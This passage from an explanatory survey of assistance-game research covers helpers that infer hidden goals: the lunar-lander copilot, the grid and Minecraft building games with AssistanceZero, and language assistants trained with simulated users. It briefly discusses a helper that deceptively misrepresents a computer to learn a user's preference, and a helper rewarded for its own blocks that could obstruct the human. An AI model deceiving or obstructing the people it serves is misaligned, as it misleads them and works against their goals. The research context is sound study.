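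The most troubling case is a helper that interferes to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, both built around ordinary processors, and the helper makes one look as if it specialized in graphics chips. The helper learns from her choice which kind she prefers and can use this later when it picks computers for her. Without the deception, her choice could have signalled her preference only if she and the helper had agreed on what each option would mean. If both can send messages freely, the helper doesn't need to mislead her.

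Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the helper's policy can still form accurate beliefs, although she may be less certain. Users of real helpers rarely know the policy in that much detail. A user who doesn't know it can still choose well from the shortened list of CUDA versions, but in the last example she would believe something false about the computer she is using.

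## Training helpers with model-free deep reinforcement learning

Malik and colleagues' exact planner goes through every possible goal, which is infeasible in the building game. A neural network can learn to help without a list of goals or an explicit model of the human. It acts, receives rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. Researchers call this *model-free* reinforcement learning because the network doesn't simulate how the world or the human will respond.

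The helper still has to work out what the human wants, so it usually needs some memory of what she has done. A *recurrent* network has one in the form of a list of numbers, $h_t$. It recalculates the list at every step from the previous list and the latest observation $o_t$, and uses the result to choose an action:

$$h_t = f_w(h_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_w(a \mid h_t)$$

Like Bayes' rule, the network combines an old summary with a new observation, but it learns how to do so instead of using a rule supplied by the designer. Training adjusts the weights $w$, which determine what the network remembers.

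Suppose a human wants either lemons or plums, and the two are equally common. Each fruit of the right kind earns a point, and each of the wrong kind loses one. A helper that picks fruit at random earns nothing on average, while one that remembers which kind the human took first and takes the same kind earns a point every time. Training therefore favours weights that make the network remember the human's choice, even though the designer never specified that the human has a goal. But the designer can't easily read the helper's belief from $h_t$ or check how sure it is.

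### A copilot for a lunar lander

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a helper for Lunar Lander, a video game in which a pilot steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. Only the pilot can see the flags. At each moment, the helper receives the craft's position, speed and angle and the pilot's latest command, and a network estimates the Q-value of each of the six possible actions. The reward penalizes speed and tilt throughout, and includes a large bonus for landing at the right site and a large penalty for crashing. The best action depends on where the site is, so the helper can get more reward by using the pilot's commands as clues to its location.

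A helper that always took the action it valued most would make the controls unresponsive, and people steer badly when they can't see the effects of their commands. Reddy and colleagues therefore have the helper keep every action $a$ that satisfies

$$Q(a) - Q_{\min} \ge (1-\alpha)(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

and carry out whichever of these is closest to the pilot's command. If the Q-values range from 0 to 10 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the helper accepts any command worth at least 4. At $\alpha = 0$ it insists on the best action, and at $\alpha = 1$ it always obeys.

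The researchers tested the helper with three simulated pilots. One often repeated its last action because it reacted slowly, one acted at random 30 per cent of the time, and one steered sideways towards the site but never fired the main engine.

| Pilot | Success alone | Success with helper | Crashes alone | Crashes with helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Erratic | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
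| Sideways only | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The helper flying alone crashed in only 16 per cent of games but landed at the right site in just 3 per cent. A helper can avoid crashing without knowing the site, so the crash rates are little evidence of whether it inferred the site. The success rates are better evidence, because each pair succeeded more often than either member did alone.

However, explicit Bayesian inference worked better than implicit inference when Reddy and colleagues gave the helper the possible landing sites and an approximate model of the slow pilot. The helper also adapted to the pilot it trained with. In a separate set of runs, a helper trained with the sideways pilot landed successfully with that pilot 46 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for a helper trained with the slow pilot and 10 per cent for one trained with the erratic pilot.

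Twelve people then played a version of the game with sturdier landing legs. With the helper, all of them succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Four people also tried to land a real quadrotor on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The helper knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. The helper improved their results too, but the experiment hardly tested whether it could infer the person's goal. It obeyed every command exactly and took over only when the person pressed nothing, so people could turn the camera themselves and leave the landing to the helper.

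The helper had no memory of earlier commands. Reddy and colleagues found that this worked better in their tasks, although they expect that inferring intent will generally require memory. A pilot who is still steering gives new evidence of her intent with each command, so memory matters less than it would with a player who reveals her goal once and moves on.

### Learning to remember what the human did

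Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, studied a task in which memory matters more. Two players have ten steps to collect objects on a 5 × 5 grid. There are ten objects of two kinds, and only the human knows which kind is worth a point. An object of the other kind loses a point. A second neural network played the human during training, and both networks learned together from the shared reward. The researchers compared four arrangements, with and without a penalty of 0.4 points each time the simulated human moved:

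| Helper | Total score | Helper's part | Total with penalty | Helper's part with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 4.9 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Has memory | 4.6 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Has no memory | 4.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| None | 4.0 | – | 1.2 | – |

Without the penalty, the helper with no memory moved in 80 per cent of steps but never collected anything. A helper that can't tell which kind of object the human wants does no better on average by collecting one than by leaving it. With the penalty, the simulated human moved very little, and the helper with memory learned to draw conclusions even from her standing still.

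The networks also learned to exchange information. When each player could see only the neighbouring cells, the helper followed the human until one of her moves revealed the goal. In another version, the helper knew the goal in half of the games, so the human had less reason to demonstrate it every time. When the helper didn't know, it moved into her view, and she stepped towards the object only if it was worth collecting. The helper's move worked as a question and her response as an answer, although nobody had programmed either. But that version had only eight possible games, and the networks had practised all of them.

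Ten people then played with helpers that saw the grid as an image. They averaged 4.2 points with a helper, significantly more than the 3.8 they averaged without one. The same helpers scored 4.6 with the simulated humans they had trained with. In 12 per cent of the games with people, the helper consistently collected the wrong fruit. Excluding these games, the average was 4.7. The helpers therefore coordinated well with people when they had the right goal, but they had learned to infer goals from simulated humans and sometimes got people's goals wrong.

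Training from images was also unreliable. Woodward and colleagues trace part of the problem to the shared reward, because each network had to account for points the other player earned without access to that player's actions. They had the two networks share one estimate of future reward during training, so that each network's training could focus on the effect of its own actions. This helped, but 64 to 75 per cent of training runs still failed, depending on the method.

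### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) to test helpers on a much larger set of goals. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing one of ten block types, including air. At every step, each player can do nothing, move one cell in any of six directions, place a block or break one. Players can only build within a limited reach, but they have an unlimited supply of blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues also made a version in which players must collect blocks first, but they chose the version with unlimited blocks so that the helper couldn't be useful just by fetching materials.

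The published number of possible actions is over 20,000. With 1,100 cells, there are 1,100 ways to break a block and 11,000 ways to place one. The six moves and the option to do nothing bring the total to about 12,100. The published number probably also includes 11,000 ways to give a block to the other player, which the network can represent but serve no purpose when blocks are unlimited. Most actions are impossible at any moment, and the program rules these out before the helper chooses.

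The plans come from houses that people built for an earlier project, *CraftAssist*, in which Gray, Srinet and colleagues (2019) developed a Minecraft bot that carries out typed instructions. They also asked people recruited online to build a house in 30 minutes, without further guidance, and recorded 2,586 houses. MBAG leaves a one-cell gap on every side of the grid, so a plan can measure at most 9 × 8 × 8 cells. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank houses that were up to twice this size.

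The figure of $10^{400}$ possible goals counts arrangements of blocks, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. For comparison, filling the 576 cells available to a house with any of ten block types gives $10^{576}$ arrangements. Almost all of these would be random heaps that nobody would call a house, so counting arrangements exaggerates how varied the actual goals are.

The released code, described on PyPI's *Minecraft Building Assistance Game* page, keeps separate sets of houses for training and testing, so the helper can't succeed by memorizing the test plans. Because both sets come from the same collection, the results show how well a helper handles new houses similar to those it trained on, but not other structures such as bridges or castles.

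### Scoring a house and a helper

The reward depends on the *edit distance* $d(s, \theta)$, the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current grid $s$ into the plan $\theta$. If a cell contains wood but should contain stone, it adds two to the distance, because someone has to break the wood and place the stone. The reward for a step is the reduction in this distance:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

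Here $s'$ is the grid after both players have acted. The formula printed in the paper has the two terms reversed, which would penalize correct blocks, but according to the paper's text, a correct action earns a point and an incorrect one loses a point.

Without discounting, the rewards for a whole game add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, regardless of who placed which block. If the human would finish the house anyway, helping increases the total reward only because the discount factor, 0.95 in these experiments, makes it better to finish sooner. Help also matters when the human would otherwise run out of time, since a game lasts at most 1,500 steps.

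Laidlaw and colleagues report three measures, averaged over 1,000 games with test houses:

- the percentage of the house that the pair completes;
- the number of blocks that the human places or breaks, which leaves out her walking;
- the percentage of the house that the helper builds, which is negative if it does more damage than good.

A good helper reduces the number of actions the human takes without reducing the percentage of the house completed. In these tests, the human was a program trained to imitate recorded players. Alone, it completed 70.8 per cent of the house on average with 200 actions.

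### How PPO learns to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the helper with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular model-free algorithm. PPO runs many games at once and compares the discounted reward that follows each action with a value network's prediction. It makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far the policy can change in one update. The helper trained for about 4.9 million steps, the equivalent of roughly 3,300 full-length games.

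| Helper | House completed | Human actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with recurrent memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without recurrent memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| … and rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| … and trained with a block-placing loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

A network trained with PPO to build alone, with the plan in view, completed 96 per cent of a house within five minutes. Training with PPO is harder when the helper can't see the plan.

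An untrained helper places blocks more or less at random. If one in ten is correct, each placement earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, while doing nothing earns 0. The clearest pattern in the early games is that placing and breaking blocks loses points, so PPO makes both less likely. As the helper places fewer blocks, it gets fewer chances to discover when a block would be correct. In Woodward and colleagues' game, by contrast, a random guess between two equally common objects loses nothing on average, so a helper can experiment while it learns.

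PPO has difficulty learning that even a sensible placement is worthwhile, because the rewards are noisy. A helper that is 60 per cent sure of a block gains 0.2 points on average by placing it, but loses a point 40 per cent of the time. The shared reward also includes the points from the human's actions, which adds more noise. The simulated human places or breaks a block about once every seven or eight steps. If these actions came at random times and were all correct, the discounted sum of the human's points would have a standard deviation of about 1.1. The helper would then need roughly 200 comparable placements or more before an average gain of 0.2 was two standard errors above zero. The value network can remove only the predictable part of this noise.

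Laidlaw and colleagues believe that PPO fails because it has to use this noisy signal to learn what the human is building and, at the same time, how to help. A helper that can't predict the plan loses points when it builds, but it gains little from learning to predict the plan unless it builds.

### What each change achieved

Laidlaw and colleagues were surprised that the helper did slightly better without recurrent memory. Even without it, the helper has some information about the past, because its view of each cell includes which player last placed or broke a block there. It can therefore distinguish a wall that the human has just torn down from one that nobody has started. This label preserves some of the most useful evidence without requiring the network to learn what to remember.

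Rewarding the helper only for its own blocks removes the noise that the human's actions add to its reward, but it abandons the assistance game and could encourage the helper to obstruct the human. Laidlaw and colleagues report that without this change, the helper either moved around without building or repeatedly placed and broke the same block, which earns almost no total reward.

A helper rewarded only for the blocks it places could gain by obstructing the human. If ten blocks are missing and the human would place five of them, the helper gets five points by cooperating, but it could get all ten by shutting the human out and finishing the house alone. It would also have no incentive to make the human's work easier or to avoid making it harder. Under the shared reward, the pair earns ten points whoever places the blocks, so getting in the human's way only delays them. On average, the human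 and the best PPO helper completed more of the house than the human did alone, so the averages show no sign of obstruction. However, this helper builds so little that it may simply be too weak to discover the strategy.

The *block-placing loss* is an additional training signal that uses the plan directly. If the helper places wood in a cell that should contain stone, this signal makes stone more likely there in future. The helper can thus learn even from a wrong block, which matters most while it knows little. Laidlaw and colleagues say in an appendix that a block of the wrong type would otherwise earn 0. This conflicts with the edit distance, which gives such a block −1, but the signal would be useful in either case. They phased out the block-placing loss over the first two million steps.

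The improvement was less gradual than it looks in the table of results. Laidlaw and colleagues also list 21 combinations of training features, and the helper built more than 1 per cent of the house in only two of them. Both had no recurrent memory, rewarded the helper only for its own blocks, and used the block-placing loss. Both also included a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the helper experimenting. Undoing any one of the three main changes in the best combination reduced the helper's share from 7.2 per cent to 0.3 per cent or less. The list gives 0.0 per cent for the helper without the block-placing loss, but the main results give 3.5 per cent for what appears to be the same combination. It is therefore unclear how much the own-block reward achieved by itself.

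The researchers also tried training the PPO network to predict the plan as a side task. Adding this task to the best combination reduced the share of the house that the helper built from 7.2 to 2.8 per cent, which suggests that poor prediction was not the whole problem. PPO still had to learn from the noisy reward how to turn a prediction into useful actions. AssistanceZero uses its predictions to plan ahead, and it built 27 per cent of the house in the same test.

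## Planning with a learned model of the goal: AssistanceZero

PPO had to learn what the human was building and how to help from the same noisy reward. Laidlaw and colleagues designed AssistanceZero to separate these two tasks. One part of its neural network predicts the plan of the house, and a search uses that prediction to compare possible actions before the helper acts.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program from 2017 that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. For any position, AlphaZero's network outputs a *policy*, which gives each move a probability, and a *value*, which estimates how the game will end. To choose a move, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many possible continuations, mostly of the moves that look best so far. The network then learns to predict the moves that the search preferred and the results of the games. A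 better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

These simulations require a way to score outcomes and predict the other player's actions. In chess, the rules determine who has won, and AlphaZero can choose the opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent also wants to win. In the building game, a helper can work out how any pair of actions will change the grid, but it can't tell whether a block will gain or lose a point or what the human will do next, because both depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero learns to predict the points and the human's actions.

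### Four outputs from one network

The network reads the history $h$ of states and actions and has four outputs, or *heads*:

- The policy head gives a probability for each action the helper could take.
- The value head estimates the discounted reward that the pair will earn from now on.
- The goal head gives each location in the grid a probability for each of the ten block types, including air.
- The human-action head gives a probability for each action the human could take next.

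All four heads share their earlier layers. Some combine information from neighbouring locations, so a row of blocks can affect the prediction for the gap at its end. Other layers give each location its own recurrent memory.

### One simulation, step by step

A simulation starts from the current history and first selects an action for the helper. It takes the action $a$ with the highest score

$$Q(h, a) + c\, \pi(a \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a)}$$

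Here $Q(h, a)$ is the average return of the earlier simulations that tried $a$ at this point, rescaled so that the lowest value seen there is 0 and the highest is 1. $N(h, a)$ is the number of those simulations, $\pi(a \mid h)$ comes from the policy head, and $c$ is a constant that Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1. An untried action gets the average value of the others.

The second term directs simulations towards actions that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has run 16 simulations from this point. Nine of them tried an action with a $Q$ of 0.8 and a policy probability of 0.5, so its score is 0.8 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 1.0. Another action has a policy probability of 0.1 and hasn't been tried, so the search uses the average value so far, say 0.7, as its $Q$. This action scores 0.7 + 0.1 × 4/1 = 1.1, so the next simulation tries it.

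The simulation then draws an action for the human at random, using the probabilities from the human-action head. The game's rules determine the new grid, and adding the new state and both actions to the history gives $h'$. The reward for this step is an average over the plans that the human might have:

$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

There are $10^{400}$ plans, too many to compute this sum term by term. But the reward for placing or breaking a block depends only on what the plan contains at that location, so ten probabilities from the goal head are enough to compute it.

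The simulation continues until it reaches a history that the search has not visited. The network evaluates the new history, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then goes back along the path and updates the $Q$ of every action on it, using the sum of the estimated rewards and the value head's estimate of what follows, with later amounts discounted.

During training, the search runs 100 simulations before each of the helper's actions. The helper then chooses an action with probability proportional to $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of simulations that tried that action, so it is eight times as likely to choose an action tried in 40 simulations as one tried in 10. Since there are thousands of possible actions, the search never tries most of them. Laidlaw and colleagues found it helpful to choose the type of action first, such as placing a block, and then the location and the kind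 of block.

### Working out one block

Suppose the goal head gives an empty location a probability of 0.7 for wood and 0.3 for air. Placing wood there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The human's next action will change this prediction. Suppose she places a block next to the location with probability 0.8 if the plan has wood there, and 0.2 if it has air. The overall probability that she places it is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If she does, Bayes' rule raises the probability of wood from 0.7 to 0.56/0.62 = 0.90. If she doesn't, it falls to 0.14/0.38 = 0.37. A well-trained goal head should give similar numbers when given the new history, although it doesn't apply Bayes' rule.

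The search can use these changes to compare plans:

- If the helper waits and places the wood only after an encouraging move, it can expect 0.95 × 0.62 × 0.81 ≈ 0.48 points, where 0.95 is the discount factor and 0.81 is the expected reward for the block after such a move.
- If it places the wood now and breaks it again after a discouraging move, it can expect 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.38 × 0.26 ≈ 0.49 points.

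Placing the block now is therefore slightly better than waiting. The search compares the two options by simulating them, so no one has to program a rule about when to wait.

Laidlaw and colleagues also reduce noise in the rewards by choosing which prediction to use for scoring. If the search scored the helper's block with the prediction after the human's move, the reward would be 0.81 in 62 per cent of simulations and −0.26 in the rest, averaging 0.4. The earlier prediction gives 0.4 directly, so the search uses it for the helper's own blocks. This is valid because the helper chooses its action without seeing the plan, so the action contains no new evidence about it.

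The human does see the plan, so the reward estimate for her actions has to use the later prediction. If she places wood in the location herself, the probability of wood might rise from 0.7 to 0.95. The expected reward for her block is then 0.9, compared with 0.4 under the earlier prediction.

### What separate locations leave out

The goal head's probabilities don't show which blocks belong together. Suppose a house may have an upper storey of 20 wooden blocks, and the helper considers it equally likely that the plan includes all of them or none. The goal head gives each of those 20 locations a probability of 0.5 for wood. It would give the same probabilities if a separate coin toss decided each block.

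The difference doesn't affect the expected reward. Points add up block by block, so filling all 20 locations is worth 0 on average in both cases. The risk is much greater with the storey, where the helper gains or loses 20 points, than with the coin tosses, where the total would usually be within 9 points of zero. A cautious planner like the one in Lavaland would need to distinguish the two cases, but AssistanceZero doesn't because it maximizes the average.

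The connection between the blocks matters more when the human starts on the upper storey. Her first block there should make the helper nearly certain of the other 19. The helper can't calculate this from the 20 separate probabilities, so the network must have learned from other houses that such blocks appear together. It can then update the probability for every location when it receives the new history.

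Sampling each block separately from its own probability would also produce a poor house, with about half of the upper storey's blocks missing. This rules out planning methods that start each simulation by sampling one complete house and treating it as the human's true goal. AssistanceZero avoids the problem by averaging the reward and predicting the human's actions directly, without first sampling a house.

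### Training with the answers

At the start of each training game, the simulator picks a house from the training set. It shows the house's plan to the simulated human and uses it to count points, but doesn't include it in the helper's observations. The simulator can also use the plan to label every location with its correct block type for training the goal head. Inferring the goal thus becomes a supervised learning problem, like recognizing objects in labelled photographs.

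The network trains on a loss with five terms, which it tries to make as small as possible. For a stretch of $n$ steps, the loss is

$$
\begin{aligned}
L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Big[\, & \lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\mathrm{MCTS}} \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat{V}(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat{p}(\theta \mid h_t) \\
& + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat{p}(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat{p}_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat{p}(a_t^H \mid h_t) \Big]
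\end{aligned}
$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. The terms have the following purposes:

- The policy term ($\lambda_1 = 1$) moves the policy head towards the actions that the search preferred.
- The value term ($\lambda_2 = 0.01$) moves the value head towards $G_t$, the discounted reward that the pair went on to earn.
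- The goal term ($\lambda_3 = 3$) penalizes the goal head for giving the true plan a low probability.
- The stability term ($\lambda_4$, rising from 0 to 30 during training) penalizes it for moving away from $\hat{p}_t(\theta)$, the prediction it made when the helper first played that step.
- The human-action term ($\lambda_5 = 1$) penalizes the human-action head for giving the human's actual action a low probability.

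The logarithm in the goal term penalizes overconfident predictions. Suppose that in situations that look alike to the helper, a location contains wood 70 per cent of the time. A prediction of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss, 0.61. A prediction of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because the loss is large in the 30 per cent of cases without wood. With enough data and a large enough network, the goal head would therefore give the same probabilities for each location as exact Bayesian inference.

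Those probabilities would be correct only for the simulated human and the training houses. The designers' assumptions about the human, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, are now in the program that simulates her and in the set of houses. After training, the helper needs no labels and infers the plan of a new house from the history alone. MindZero, by Zhang and colleagues, learns to infer goals without labels even during training.

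Laidlaw and colleagues added the stability term because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. The way they collected data probably contributes to this. In each round of training, the helper plays 64 steps in each of 256 parallel games. A full game lasts 1,500 steps, so the same houses can stay in use for 23 rounds, and the network could learn to recognize them instead of learning how houses look in general. The stability term makes this harder by keeping the network's predictions close to the ones it made during play, before it had trained on those steps.

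### Results with the simulated human

Laidlaw and colleagues trained and tested AssistanceZero with the same simulated human they used for PPO. In the tests, the search ran only 20 simulations per action, about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time during a Minecraft game.

| Helper | House completed | Human actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
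| Best PPO helper | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in the tests | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated human took 21 per cent fewer actions than when working alone, and the pair completed more of the house. This amounts to about 30 per cent fewer human actions for each percentage point of the house completed. AssistanceZero achieved this with the shared reward, without the own-block reward that gave the best PPO helper an incentive to obstruct the human.

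Removing the search during tests made no measurable difference, evidently because the policy head had learned to choose actions about as good as those the search would have found. AssistanceZero's advantage over PPO therefore can't come from extra computation during play. Once the search is removed, the helper can act without using the goal head, and its inference about the plan is then implicit in the network, as it is in a PPO helper. But the goal head still runs on the same memory, so a designer can read its predictions of what the house will look like.

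The researchers also trained two versions with one component missing. They appear to have tested these in fewer games, as the margins of error are much wider:

| Version | House completed | Human actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.5% ± 3.2 | 154 ± 9 | 25.2% ± 4.6 |
| Without recurrent memory | 69.0% ± 3.6 | 192 ± 11 | −0.6% ± 5.2 |
| Without the stability term | 76.8% ± 2.6 | 167 ± 10 | 18.1% ± 5.1 |

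Without memory, the AssistanceZero helper was useless. PPO did slightly better without it than with it, perhaps because a helper that has hardly learned to build has little use for memory. AssistanceZero's goal head can learn from its labels what to remember, even if the helper has placed no blocks. The helper built less without the stability term, but this evidence is weaker because the ranges with and without the term overlap.

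### Did PPO have the same chance?

AssistanceZero trained for 500 rounds, and each round ran 64 steps in each of 256 games. The total was about 8.2 million steps, equal to about 5,500 full-length games and two thirds more than PPO's 4.9 million steps.

AssistanceZero also made more use of each step. It stored its most recent 262,144 steps and trained on 65,536 of them in every round, four times as many as it collected, while PPO trained on each new batch three times. The two methods differed much more in search. At 100 simulations per step, AssistanceZero evaluated around 800 million imagined situations during training, while PPO did not search.

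The comparison thus doesn't show how AssistanceZero and PPO would perform with the same experience or computing time. More training alone probably wouldn't have made PPO succeed, since most of its versions had learned to build almost nothing. But Laidlaw and colleagues report no PPO run of equal length.

It is also hard to tell which part of AssistanceZero matters most. Adding goal prediction to the best PPO helper made it worse, so the goal labels are not enough by themselves. The other differences between the two methods include AssistanceZero's search, its predictions of the human's actions and its reuse of stored steps, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train versions that each left out one of these.

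### What the method requires

AssistanceZero can learn only where designers can supply several things, including a fast simulator. The search uses the simulator's rules to calculate the result of every imagined action, so the simulator has to run many times for each step of a training game. The researchers wrote their own version of Minecraft's building rules in Python and C, which runs about 100 times as fast as the real game and needs only one processor core. They connect it to Minecraft when people play.

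The designers also need a large set of realistic goals to train the goal head, and here they used the CraftAssist houses. A helper trained on random heaps of blocks couldn't learn that walls continue or that roofs tend to be symmetrical.

The reward has to be easy to compute for any goal and any state. In the building game, it also splits into separate contributions from each location and each player. If the value of a window depended on where the other windows were, the goal head's separate probabilities would not be enough to calculate the expected reward.

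Finally, the method needs a program that simulates the human for millions of steps. AssistanceZero learns a best response to this program, so a helper that does well in the simulator may still misread a real player.

### From houses to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues published their code and trained models, but no independent replication or direct extension of the algorithm seems to have appeared by October 2026. They suggested that future work train language models in assistance games. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written task description. One language model would play the user, and another would judge the result.

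For a coding assistant, the goal could be a set of tests that the program has to pass. If the user couldn't see some of the tests, the assistant would gain by looking for bugs she hadn't noticed.

This proposal describes a game, but not how AssistanceZero would solve it. The goal head chooses among ten block types at each location, and a task in ordinary language has no such list of options. The search would also need to score every imagined message under many possible tasks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) states that existing methods for solving assistance games, including AssistanceZero, can't be applied to conversations and goals in natural language.

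Their own method keeps the explicit belief and a short search but drops the training. A language model lists and weights several guesses about what the user wants, then simulates the user's answer to a possible question. The assistant asks the question only if it expects the answer to improve the result enough to justify the trouble of asking. In a test on household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the simulated user's preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

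In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) also train an assistant with a hidden goal, but without the goal head or the search. The assistant writes descriptions for an image generator. The researchers remove some of the details from a full description and turn the rest into a short request. A simulated user knows the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. The reward is the share of the missing details that appear in the assistant's final description, so an assistant that recovers three out of four earns 0.75. As in the building game, the designers can calculate the reward because they hid the goal themselves.

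In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image significantly better while asking significantly fewer questions. But users in this game only make a request and answer questions, so the assistant never has to infer a goal from watching them do part of the work.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) come closest to the original proposal. They cite AssistanceZero and train small language models in conversations with a simulated user who has a hidden intent. The assistant sees only the messages, while two other language models see the intent and score the whole conversation from 0 to 10.

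Both projects use model-free reinforcement learning, which failed in the building game. It works better here, probably because a language model can already write sensible replies before this training begins. The model doesn't have to learn by trial and error that acting is worthwhile, as the PPO-trained assistant had to in that game.

Much of the recent work on assistants and simulated users did not start from assistance games. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) traces a line of such training that includes the 2025 systems SWEET-RL and UserRL. The rewards also differ. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), an assistant learns from the average rating of its turns, which is closer to RLHF than to counting correct blocks.

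Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants on 283 people, who worked on writing tasks and chose between two assistants' replies at every turn. The assistant trained with a language model that had only been told to act like a user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real people's messages won 58.1 per cent. The two trained assistants had the same judges and training algorithm, and differed only in the simulated user they practised with.

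## Modelling the human whom the helper trains with

A helper that infers goals from actions also depends on the simulated human it trains with. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the helper's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had a different goal.

A helper that trains with a player who rarely makes mistakes will overestimate how reliably real players' actions reflect their goals, like an observer that assumes too high a $\beta$. If a real player places a block by mistake, the helper may start extending a wall that she doesn't want.

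### Cooks who trained with copies of themselves

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of the training partner in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Both players know the goal, so the agent only has to coordinate with the other cook, not infer a reward.

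Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with a population of similar agents. A third kind trained with a *behaviour clone*, a network that learns from recorded play to predict a person's next action. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people. They used half the recordings to train this clone and the other half to train a second clone, which stood in for people in the tests.

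The agents that had trained with each other scored very well together and much worse with the second clone. Agents trained with the first clone scored considerably higher with the second clone. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one agent. The agents trained with a clone again scored significantly higher overall, although the gap was smaller. They were ahead in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the other agents in the remaining two.

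The failures came from habits that had caused no problems in training. In one kitchen, the self-trained agents used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 3 points against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. When the players share the reward, an agent that assumes its partner is perfect may choose a plan worth 8 points and get only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

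People learned to work round the agents' habits, which the second clone could not do. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the gap was smaller with people. They also tested a planner that assumed its partner would act exactly like the first clone. It got stuck in loops when paired with the second clone, so precise planning with a slightly wrong model can do more harm than good. When AssistanceZero plans, it samples the human's actions from predicted probabilities, which should make it less sensitive to errors in its model.

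Another explanation for the main result is that clones behave more randomly than trained agents, so their partners learn to handle more situations. Carroll and colleagues consider this unlikely, because training with a population should also have made agents robust but did not. Later work suggests that the right kind of variety helps. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent, CoMeDi, that trained with partners following deliberately different conventions. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner.

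An agent trained with partners who all pursue the best score, even in different ways, can still fail with a person who has other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a person in a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An agent that had trained with a pool of high-scoring partners added onions to her tomato soup anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper therefore recommends including partners with preferences that the game's score doesn't reward. This case is closer to an assistance game, because the agent has to notice what the person wants.

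### Three ways to simulate a builder

For the building game, Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans from three families.

The first family of human models maximizes reward. One is a PPO network with a bonus for varied actions, which approximates the Boltzmann rule, and the other uses AlphaZero. Neither learns from recordings of people.

The second family consists of behaviour clones. Five people played 18 games in total. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced Minecraft player assisted without seeing the plan. The two could watch each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one clone on the solo games, one on the assisted games and one on all 18.

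The clones have memory, although the game's definition lets the human's policy depend only on the state and the plan. Memory improves the predictions, and it may let one network represent several people, since a player's early moves give some idea of her skill.

The third family uses piKL, which Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. piKL runs Monte Carlo tree search guided by the policy of a behaviour clone. The family has one piKL model for each of the three clones.

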